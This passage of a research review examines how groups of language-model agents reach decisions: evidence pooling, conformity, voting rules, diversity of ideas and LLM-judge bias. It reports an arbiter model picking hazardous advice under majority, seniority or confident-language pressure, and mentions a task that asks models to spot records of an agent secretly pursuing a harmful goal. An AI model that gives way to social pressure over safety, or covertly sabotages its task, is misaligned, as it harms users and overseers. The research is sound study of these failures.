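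The question and the evidence stayed the same while the social setting varied. When the arbiter and agents were DeepSeek models, the arbiter never chose the hazardous advice after a neutral debate or when only one of the five agents argued for it. When three did, it chose that advice every time. It also did so in 86% of cases when an agent arguing for the hazardous advice had a senior job title. When the agents on the unsafe side sounded certain and those on the safe side sounded cautious, the arbiter chose the hazardous advice in 100% of cases, compared with 6% when both sides expressed measured confidence. Three other models were also highly susceptible to all three kinds of pressure.

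Counting opinions could explain the majority result, as it could for Ko and colleagues' representative agents, and the unsafe majority also contributed more of the arguments in the debate. The results for job titles and confident language are better evidence of bias, because neither makes hazardous advice safer. All of these figures describe the arbiter's decision and don't show whether the debating agents changed their minds. The researchers had also told some of those agents to argue for the unsafe side.

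The effect of longer debates is unclear. Under a hazardous majority, the arbiter ignored safety warnings more often as the number of rounds increased. It made fewer unsafe decisions in the third round, but this was because formatting failures left most of its replies without a usable decision. Mao and colleagues say elsewhere that the main experiment had no such failures, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the trend across rounds deserves little weight.

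Unsafe decisions fell to 2% or less when the arbiter had to answer from the evidence before reading the debate and could change its answer only in response to new evidence. But the DeepSeek model had already rejected the hazardous advice in every case when it worked alone. The cases therefore don't test whether an arbiter with this safeguard would correct a dangerous first answer when the debating agents had recognized the danger.

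## Problems that require agents to pool evidence

In the personal disputes and news stories of the last section, agents stated their facts and later dropped them. Agents can also decide badly because they never mention a fact that only they know. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, but the group can find the best one by combining facts that individual members hold.

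### A small example

Suppose three agents must choose a site for a clinic. All three know that the northern site has lower rent and a larger building. Each also knows a different point in favour of the southern site: a direct bus line, planning permission or a pharmacy next door. As in the earlier choice between suppliers, if the points count equally, each agent alone prefers the north by two points to one, but together they have three points for the south and only two for the north.

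All three agents prefer the better site, the south, only after each has shared its private point. If one agent shares, it still prefers the north and the other two see a tie, which is not enough to change the decision. If two agents share, those two see a tie and only the third prefers the south.

Shared points also have a better chance of coming up. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning any point it knows. A point that all three know is missed only if all three omit it, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A private point, which only one agent knows, comes up 40% of the time, and all three private points come up in only 6.4% of discussions (0.4³). Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that human groups discussed shared information much more than private information and chose the best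 option less often than groups whose members all knew everything.

### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested language models on HiddenBench, their set of 65 hidden profiles. They first posted the paper in May 2025 and published the latest version at a 2026 machine learning conference.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a massive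 fire has blocked the truck. These facts rule out East Town, leaving North Hill, which can still be reached by a driveway. This task is harder than choosing the clinic, because an agent that knows only the river level has little reason to think it matters.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 tasks that GPT-4.1 agents working alone got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, but at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. This selection largely explains the low accuracy before discussion, so how far discussion raises accuracy is more informative.

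The agents voted, discussed the problem in messages of one or two sentences and voted again. Nobody told them that the others had different facts. The table compares their accuracy with that of single agents or people who had all the facts.

| Who decided | Scattered facts, before discussion | Scattered facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
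| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, the same three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

People scored lower than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they were better at pooling facts through discussion. Discussion closed just over half of the gap between people's initial score and their score with all the facts, compared with just under a third for GPT-4.1. Strong individual reasoning did not guarantee good pooling. After discussion, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was still 75 points below its own score with all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing.

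Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. These figures are rough because Li and colleagues used different tasks for each group size, sometimes only five tasks. A decline would still be unsurprising, because each extra agent holds another fact that has to be mentioned. If each private fact independently had an 80% chance of being mentioned, groups of three would mention all their facts in 51% of discussions, and groups of seven in 21%.

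### Facts unsaid, unasked for or unused

When facts are split among the members of a group, the group may fail because members don't state them, don't ask one another for them, or don't use them after hearing them. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues attached all of an agent's facts to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because the facts went unsaid.

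In another condition, an extra agent summarised what the others had said after each round. Accuracy rose to only 24.1% for GPT-4.1, as one would expect if the agents had never mentioned the crucial facts. It rose to 71.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since a summary can't contain a fact that nobody has stated, either the Gemini agents had overlooked facts already in the discussion, or the summaries prompted them to share more. Failure to use the evidence may therefore have contributed to their errors.

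The evidence that agents fail to ask questions is weaker, because no condition changed only whether they asked. Li and colleagues rely partly on transcripts, in which agents running better models remarked that a point was new to them and probed for missing facts, while those running weaker models quickly agreed. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the prompt mentioned that agents might have different information, and to 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Single agents with all the facts still did much better, at 73.3%.

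A fixed procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, the agents summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any mention of private information. The typical improvement is probably smaller, because accuracy on these tasks started unusually low. Ordinary discussion took GPT-4.1 to 32.1% across the larger set of four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% on the whole benchmark.

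Adding a dissenter helped less reliably. When one of four agents took an adversarial stance, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. If a model's agents already share their facts, a dissenter may only lower their accuracy.

In August 2026, Babu and colleagues published a system that adapts the procedure during the discussion. Before each message, every agent states how likely it thinks each option is. A controller uses these estimates and the transcript to detect disagreement, repetition and confidence unsupported by new evidence. It can then have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute an unshared fact. It assigns challenges to the agent that disagrees most and requests for unshared facts to the agent that has spoken least.

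Babu and colleagues report that their system was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion across 12 models, and sometimes more accurate than agents that had all the evidence. A statistical guarantee limits how far each intervention is likely to fall short of the best one available, but only as measured by the designers' score for the next step of the discussion, which is a rough guide to whether the final answer will be correct. Checking an intervention also requires the models to generate the messages that would follow from each alternative, so the system uses more computation than the visible discussion alone would require.

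### Replaying human discussions

Group members can also contribute different reasoning about facts that everyone can see. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used the Wason selection task to test whether agents preserve such differences as people do. In an example of the task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back, you must turn over E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule.

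Shao replaced each participant in 100 recorded human discussions with an agent that started from that participant's answer. In the main prompt, Shao told each agent to defend this answer and repeated it at every turn. Agents could speak or pass, and they saw neither the solution nor the others' starting answers. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

The main measure was full consensus, meaning that every member of a group ended with the same answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached it, depending on how Shao counted people who stayed silent or never updated their answer. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always posted. Among the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning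 mode.

Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data. The planned comparison covered all 100 groups and gave larger gaps, of 62 and 72 points, but these are partly due to the silent participants. Another check, using only the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 points, almost the same as in the 45 groups.

Shao also had the agents work on the task without seeing one another's messages and tried a version that replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The table shows how often all the agents in a group agreed and how often they agreed on a wrong answer.

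| Condition | Chat: agreed | Chat: agreed and wrong | Reasoning: agreed | Reasoning: agreed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cards, peers hidden | 31.0% | 4.7% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Usual cards, peers visible | 87.0% | 32.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Reworded cards, peers visible | 80.0% | 43.3% | 98.7% | 74.0% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on seeing peers. With peers visible, correct consensus rose from 26.3% to 55.0%, but wrong consensus increased almost sevenfold. In reasoning mode, the agents usually agreed without any exchange, probably because each abandoned its assigned answer and solved a familiar puzzle. When peers were visible, some of these groups agreed on a wrong answer.

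With the reworded cards, almost three quarters of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer, so unanimity was poor evidence of correctness. Shao did not test the reworded version with peers hidden, so the result does not show whether the agents misled one another. The new wording also made the rule less natural, and the agents may have made the same mistake separately.

Too much consensus is a fault here because the agents were supposed to stand in for people. But whether agents agree more or less than people may depend on the task. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had. That comparison involved only 20 people in five groups, so it is weak evidence.

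### Discussion among different models

Answers can also improve when nearly all groups reach agreement. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). Each model first answered alone, then the three exchanged short messages, typically around seven words long, for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. All but three of more than 1,200 groups did so. The researchers compared each group's consensus with the average of its three initial answers, so averaging alone could not explain a gain.

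In the estimation task, the models judged how many plastic discs were in a jar from 14 photographs. Discussion reduced the mean squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 to 0.164 (about 16%). This means a typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. When the models answered again in private, their individual error had fallen from 0.230 to 0.159 (31%). Showing the models one another's estimates without letting them talk also helped, but less.

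For the other tasks, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). They report the improvements as effect sizes, the average reduction in error divided by the standard deviation of that reduction across groups.

| Task | What the groups judged | Effect size, mixed groups | Groups of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimation | Discs in 14 photographs | 0.40 | No significant gain |
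| Peer review | 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2024 conference | 0.25 | No significant gain on 20 papers |
| Hidden malicious behaviour | 25 records of an agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Sports forecasting | 44 results at the 2026 World Cup | 0.29 | Not tested |

These improvements are modest but consistent. A general rise in suspicion is unlikely to explain the result on malicious behaviour. Such a rise would improve the score, because the analysis covers only records that contained sabotage. But the models also rated 25 harmless records, and the highest average suspicion for those was almost the same before and after discussion (2.7 and 2.8 out of 10).

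In the sports task, discussion improved the forecast for 31 of the 44 events. The resulting forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models had no recent news. With only 44 events, the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

### Why independent errors matter

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that discussion among three copies of one model did not significantly improve on averaging the copies' separate answers. This held for all three models in both tasks where they tested such groups. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o voted no more accurately after reading one another's reasoning than after reconsidering alone.

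Differences between models help even before any discussion. Suppose the agents' errors are zero on average, with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of n answers then has this error variance:

Variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With three independent agents, ρ is 0 and averaging reduces the variance to a third. If ρ is 0.9, about 93% of the variance remains. A bias that all the agents share is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

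Shared errors also limit discussion, just as peers who share one signal add little evidence on a factual question. If every copy of a model overlooks the discs at the back of the jar, none of them can point out the mistake to the others, but a different model might notice it.

Mixed groups could also improve because the weaker members defer to the strongest one, which can't happen in a group of equally good copies. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. In numerical estimation, peer review and sports forecasting, the average of the best single model's separate answers was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus. The best model was Gemini for numerical estimation and sports forecasting, but Claude for peer review. A mixed group is therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best for the task.

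Mixing different models can't replace sharing facts, however. The agents in HiddenBench were usually copies of one model but had different information, and their main failure was not disclosing it.

### Voting or consensus

After the agents talk, the group needs a rule for turning their views into one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of rule in groups of three agents, mainly running Llama 3 8B. The agents either revised a shared answer until enough of them accepted it (consensus) or discussed for three rounds and then voted on competing answers (voting).

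Consensus worked better than voting on three knowledge tests, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but voting worked better on three reasoning tests, by an average of 13.2 points. The researchers suggest that consensus makes the agents check one another's facts, while voting allows several lines of reasoning.

The gaps vary widely between individual tests. On the knowledge tests, consensus led by 1.3 to 4.9 points, and the smallest gap was well within the variation between runs. On the reasoning tests, voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR (murder mysteries), 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 0.2 on StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning). The MuSR gap arose largely because Llama 3 8B failed to follow the instructions when it worked alone or under a consensus rule. The 70B version did follow them, and the large gain disappeared. Without MuSR, the average advantage of voting falls to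 about 6.7 points.

Consensus rules also led to less discussion than voting rules, with an average of 1.4 rounds compared with 3.4. This could matter, because Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly as agents talked for longer before voting. Protecting the agents' independence raised accuracy by 3.3 points when each agent drafted an answer before seeing anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when agents could see one another's latest answers but could not discuss them.

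*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the comparison with four models on a legal task. The agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement followed from them. The table shows average accuracy on questions from three years.

| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
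| Qwen3 8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus worked better for the two larger models, and voting worked better for the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that stronger models can correct one another during a debate, whereas weaker ones agree too readily. Reasoning ability alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 8B were about equally accurate on their own but did better under different rules. The rules differ by only 2 to 4 points, and results vary by up to 3 points between runs, so four models can't establish a firm threshold for when consensus becomes the better rule.

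Under both rules, discussion helped some models and hurt others. Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 8B did better than a single agent, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse. Qwen3 32B lost 4 points under voting and was slightly less accurate under consensus. More rounds tended to reduce accuracy here too. In one case, all three agents began with the correct answer, but one raised a mistaken objection and the other two adopted it.

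The older advice to use voting for reasoning tasks still fits the small models, since both 8B models did better with voting on the legal questions. It fails for the larger models, and the original evidence that voting had a large advantage came partly from a small model's trouble with instructions. The legal study did not test knowledge separately, so it leaves open the weaker claim that consensus suits knowledge questions. Developers would do better to compare both rules on their own model and task than to choose one by the type of task alone.

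Voting has the advantage of leaving disagreement visible. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for their mid-range models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes about 48%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A developer could use split votes to decide which cases to send to a lawyer. A group that must reach consensus gives less warning, because its members may have stopped disagreeing without resolving the problem.

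## Generating ideas and grading texts

A group of agents answering a legal question must settle on one answer, but a group proposing research projects can offer many good ideas. The agents proposing projects may have no majority answer to adopt, so collective bias appears as a loss of variety. Panels of agents that grade texts do give definite answers, as marks. Researchers compare these marks with those of human markers and check whether changing an irrelevant detail changes a panel's verdicts.

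*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recounts research showing that, contrary to the popular claim, brainstorming groups of people don't produce more ideas than individuals, partly because people can't think of new ideas while they listen to others. Agents don't have this problem, but each one usually reads the earlier messages before it writes, which could make its ideas more similar to those already proposed.

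### Counting distinct ideas

Chen and colleagues measure variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculate the similarity of each pair of texts, which is 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones. They arrange these similarities in a square table, the matrix K, and divide every entry by the number of texts, n. The score depends on the eigenvalues of K/n, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Each eigenvalue gives the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of meaning.

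Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the eigenvalues. It is zero when one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and it is largest when all are equal.

For two ideas with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.56, and the score is about 1.75. Two identical ideas (s = 1) have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1, while two unrelated ideas (s = 0) have two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2.

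A large collection can have a low score even if it contains no copies. Suppose every pair of 50 proposals on one topic has a similarity of 0.8. One eigenvalue is then 0.804, the other 49 are 0.004 each, and the score is about 3.5. The proposals share so much content that they count as only three or four distinct ideas.

The Vendi score matches human judgement fairly well. When five doctoral students compared pairs of proposal sets and chose the more varied set in each, the score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases.

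### Who is in the group

Chen and colleagues collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. In the main experiments, three agents running DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic and then produced one proposal as a group. The researchers held 50 separate discussions per topic for each kind of group.

Since each discussion produced only one proposal, the score measures how much proposals differed between groups. A low score means that groups that never saw one another's work made similar proposals, not that agents within a group repeated one another.

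The table shows the scores for five kinds of group and the ratings out of ten that DeepSeek-V3 gave to 60 proposals from each kind.

| Agents in the group | Vendi score, all topics combined | Vendi score within a topic | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
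| A mix of senior and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The combined scores partly reflect differences between topics, such as robotics and fairness. The students' lead over the interdisciplinary experts is 74% in the combined scores but 25% within a topic. Leader-led groups have the second-highest combined score but one of the lowest scores within a topic. The paper's figures conflict for groups of researchers without distinct roles. Their score within a topic is 3.09 in one comparison, but another implies about 1.66, so it is unclear whether these groups produced the most varied proposals or the least varied.

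The student groups' titles were more varied than the expert groups'. On neuroscience, the experts' sample titles repeatedly combined multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the students' covered memory replay in the hippocampus, attention and alternatives to the usual method of training neural networks. Across all topics, the experts' 924 titles contained 729 different words, compared with 958 in the students' 632 titles. Conformity may not be the cause, because an instruction to combine several fields could lead separate groups to similar combinations even if no agent deferred to another.

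Deference is easier to see in the leader-led groups. The leader gave each collaborator a direction to explore, and in the published examples the final title recombined those directions. Collaborators opened with agreeable phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and with objections in fewer than 1%. But the leader had told them what to discuss, so some of this deference was following instructions. The collaborators wrote about 337 words per session, compared with 1,203 for the students, which left them less room to propose a new direction.

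Seniority alone did not reduce variety. When three agents talked as equals, those with a senior description scored 3.02 on average and those with a junior description scored 2.89. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows the range of ideas only when the group has a hierarchy. That fits the leader-led groups but explains the interdisciplinary groups less well, because their description mentions no leader. Mixing three different models raised the interdisciplinary score from 2.20 to 2.94, so sharing a model probably contributed to the similarity of those groups' ideas.

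Differences between batches of runs can be almost as large as the differences between kinds of group. Leader-led groups scored 2.79 at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, but 2.29 at 0.7. Randomness alone is unlikely to cause this dip, so the runs at 0.7, which came from an earlier batch, may have differed in some other way. The dip of 0.5 is nearly as large as the gap of 0.56 between students and experts. The comparison between leader-led groups and groups without distinct roles is more reliable, because the leader-led groups were less varied at all three temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 had almost no effect, unlike in Okawa's debates.

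### Variety and quality

The interdisciplinary experts' proposals varied the least overall but received the highest ratings for quality and novelty. The students' proposals received the lowest ratings on both. Low variety and high novelty are compatible because a proposal can be novel compared with existing research and still resemble 49 others from the same kind of group.

Chen and colleagues call the quality gap modest because it is only 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. However, the ratings varied so little that this gap is about 1.5 standard deviations. The model that wrote the proposals also rated them, and it may give higher scores to text that sounds sophisticated, though it rated the students' proposals the easiest to carry out.

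The better group therefore depends on the purpose. A laboratory that needs one ambitious proposal might prefer the experts, if it trusts the ratings. A funder that wants 50 proposals to choose from would gain more from the students, because similar proposals are likely to share the same weaknesses.

### Larger groups and fuller communication

Chen and colleagues report that variety per agent, which is the Vendi score divided by the number of agents, fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. The Vendi score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics.

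Each score describes 50 proposals, regardless of group size. If the extra agents had made no difference, variety per agent would still have fallen to 0.44 (3.09 ÷ 7). The result shows that each extra agent adds little variety, but not that extra agents reduce it.

The researchers also argue that dense communication makes groups converge too early. To counter this, they tried the nominal group technique, in which each agent writes down its ideas before it reads anyone else's. The discussions began with more varied ideas, but the added variety did not carry over to the final proposals.

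In all three comparisons, groups produced at least as much variety when every agent could read the whole conversation as when the agents first wrote separately. Groups without distinct roles scored 3.13 for variety with full visibility and 2.67 with separate writing. Student groups scored 2.24 and 2.20, which is not a significant difference. Interdisciplinary groups running GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, scored 2.82 and 2.53.

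Having agents work independently at first may have little effect if the group later discards the more unusual ideas during discussion. But the two procedures also differed in who spoke in each round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading other agents' messages. The GPT-5.1 groups scored only 1.66 in an ordinary discussion, which suggests that the details of a procedure can greatly affect the score.

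Ideas can become more varied within a discussion while separate discussions remain alike. With each round, the average position of the ideas moved less, but the ideas spread further around it. Agents can add different details to a proposal without changing its subject, so 50 groups may each explore their topic more widely and still finish with similar proposals.

### How much variety does discussion remove?

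These experiments compare different kinds of groups, so they don't show how much variety a group loses because its agents interact. Measuring that requires comparing groups with agents that work alone with the same resources. For example, if three agents each write one message in each of five rounds, the group writes 15 messages per proposal. A researcher could have a single agent write 15 messages before each proposal, then compare 50 of its proposals with 50 from groups to see whether having several agents makes a difference.

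The researcher could also use the 15 messages for 15 separate proposals. This is the more relevant alternative for someone who wants many ideas, because it shows what they give up by having a group discuss one proposal. The comparison would have to account for quality, since 15 quick proposals might be more varied but less useful than one that a group has discussed.

Some of the similarity exists before any agents interact. Chen and colleagues had single models write proposals and found that the proposals varied less when the models had stronger alignment, the training that steers a model towards the answers people want. Separate groups can produce similar proposals because they share a bias, like the political groups that drifted towards their model's favoured position.

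The kind of task also affects how varied the ideas are to begin with. Across four tasks, agents gave a narrow range of answers on physics and policy and the widest range on AI research, ahead of creative writing. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their experiments on roles and communication with the other tasks, where the effects might differ. On a physics problem with one correct solution, a narrow range may be what the user needs.

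### A strict judge and a lenient one

When agents grade a text, they can agree on a mark that is too low. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Consensus*, using 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles. Human markers had already scored each text on several criteria, such as content and organisation for the essays and coherence for the summaries. The researchers used a scale from 1 to 5 and tested GPT-4o mini and five models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

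In the main panel, two copies of a model graded each text, one told to be strict and the other lenient. Over four more rounds, each judge read the other's marks and reasons and could revise its own. The panel's mark was the average of their final marks. For comparison, Song and colleagues tested single judges and pairs with identical, neutral instructions.

They measured error as the root mean square difference between the judges' marks and the human marks, and also calculated the rank correlation between the two. The table shows averages over the six models.

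| Who graded | Essays: average mark | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average mark | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
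| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |

The strict and lenient pair was less accurate than one neutral judge on both tasks, and most of the loss came from the unequal roles. On essays, the pair's error was 0.291 higher than the single judge's, while two neutral judges had an error only 0.089 higher. On summaries, the increases were 0.131 for the strict and lenient pair and 0.005 for the neutral pair.

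When two neutral judges graded essays, most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from one model, Gemma 3 12B. Its error rose from 0.643 with one judge to 1.035 with two, which was worse than with unequal roles. Without this model, the average error is 0.645 for one neutral judge and 0.672 for two.

### Why the strict judge had more influence

If the judges had met halfway between the marks that strict and lenient judges gave alone, the essays would have averaged 3.15 and the summaries 3.95. The actual averages were 2.90 and 3.83, which are about 80% of the way from the lenient mark to the strict one for essays and about 71% for summaries.

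The wording of the prompts may have contributed to this. For essays, the prompt told the lenient judge to lower any high mark it had given without evidence, but only allowed the strict judge to raise a mark that was too harsh. For summaries, the prompts told both judges to correct such marks, and the strict judge had a smaller advantage. Criticism may also be easier to support than praise, since a judge can quote a spelling mistake but can't easily point to the absence of one.

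Song and colleagues argue that the strict instructions had a much stronger effect than the lenient ones, but they compare both with the human marks, which were higher than the neutral judge's. Compared with the neutral judge's marks, the strict instructions lowered essay marks by 0.61 and the lenient ones raised them by 0.23. For summaries, the strict instructions lowered marks by 0.26 and the lenient ones raised them by 0.29, so the strict instructions had a clearly stronger effect only on essays. The summary comparison is also uncertain because the neutral judge's prompt described the judge as "strict and consistent".

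### Errors in the marks and in the ranking

If a judge marks every essay 0.7 points too low, its ranking is still perfect, and adding 0.7 to every mark removes the error. The strict judge alone ranked the texts almost as well as the neutral judge, so much of its extra error was probably a uniform shift like this. The strict and lenient pair ranked the texts less well, and adding the same amount to every mark can't correct a ranking.

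The lenient judge had the lowest error on both tasks but ranked the texts less accurately than the neutral judge. The human marks were fairly high, so a generous judge could come closer to them without distinguishing good texts from bad ones any better. The error matters to a teacher checking whether essays meet a fixed standard, but awarding a prize requires a reliable ranking.

### Agreement without accuracy

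The strict and lenient judges usually moved closer together, but this was a poor indicator of accuracy. The table compares the gap between their final essay marks with the pair's error.

| Model | Final gap between the judges | Error of the pair | Error of one neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.002 | 1.281 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.021 | 1.077 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.093 | 0.526 | 0.528 |
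| Gemma 3 12B | 0.170 | 0.922 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.213 | 1.207 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The Qwen3.5 27B judges agreed almost perfectly and had the largest error. Their average mark started at 2.76, well below the human average of 3.49, and fell to 2.32 over the discussion. The Gemma 3 4B judges barely moved towards each other, and their error was among the smallest. The Gemma 3 27B judges converged on marks close to the human ones, so they didn't lose accuracy.

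Song and colleagues also tested whether anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, made the judges' marks less accurate. They hid each judge's marks from the other and left only the written reasons. The final gap between the judges' marks on essays grew from 0.176 to 0.385, so seeing the marks had helped them agree. But the error also grew, from 0.935 to 1.040 on essays and from 0.813 to 0.994 on summaries, so anchoring can't be the main cause of the low accuracy. Criticism may sound harsher without a mark beside it, since a judge can criticise an essay's weak conclusion and still give the essay a four.

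Two neutral judges each marked every text five times, for ten evaluations in total, but on average they did no better than a single judge. Song and colleagues did not test a lone judge that reconsidered its marks four times, so the small loss with two neutral judges could come from repeated revision rather than from reading a peer's marks.

### Verdicts that change for irrelevant reasons

A judge can also be unreliable because details that should not matter affect its verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with judges that chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They changed the judges' prompt by swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one answer without meaning to improve it, claiming that most people preferred one answer, or asking the judge to reason through the task itself before judging. The consistency rate is the share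 of verdicts that stayed the same after such a change.

In the debates, one agent acted as judge and another as critic. The judge gave a verdict, the critic responded with criticism and its own verdict, and the judge could then revise its choice. The table shows how consistent DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were on questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, when the critic was also DeepSeek-V3.

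| Change to the prompt | Before the debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the opposite order | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| One answer made longer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Judge reasons through the task first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

Across nine pairings of judge and critic, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points on average after the first round and then changed little. Of the four changes, the claim about what most people prefer is the closest to a test of conformity, and it produced the smallest drop, about 4 points.

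Ma and colleagues interpret the drops as an increase in bias, but some of them may be ordinary variation. Each extra message in a debate can vary from run to run, so consistency could fall even if the judge became no more sensitive to order, length or popularity. To rule this out, the researchers would need to repeat the debates with unaltered prompts. The consistency rate also counts changes in either direction, so a judge that moves away from the popular answer looks as biased as one that moves towards it.

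Ma and colleagues largely prevented the drop by using a critic with a modification called PINE, which stops the order of the answers from affecting the model. When the order changed on MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini kept 79.3% of its verdicts when judging alone. After three rounds with a critic, it kept 64.8% if the critic was an ordinary copy of itself and 83.1% if the critic used PINE. This suggests that critics can pass on their own sensitivity to order. The PINE critic ran on an older model, though, so the judge may also have given it little weight.

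Keeping the judges apart was safer than having them debate. When several judges gave separate verdicts and another model either selected one or wrote its own after reading them all, consistency was only about 1.4 points lower than with a single judge. With three or four judges, the loss was no longer significant.

### How the two grading results fit together

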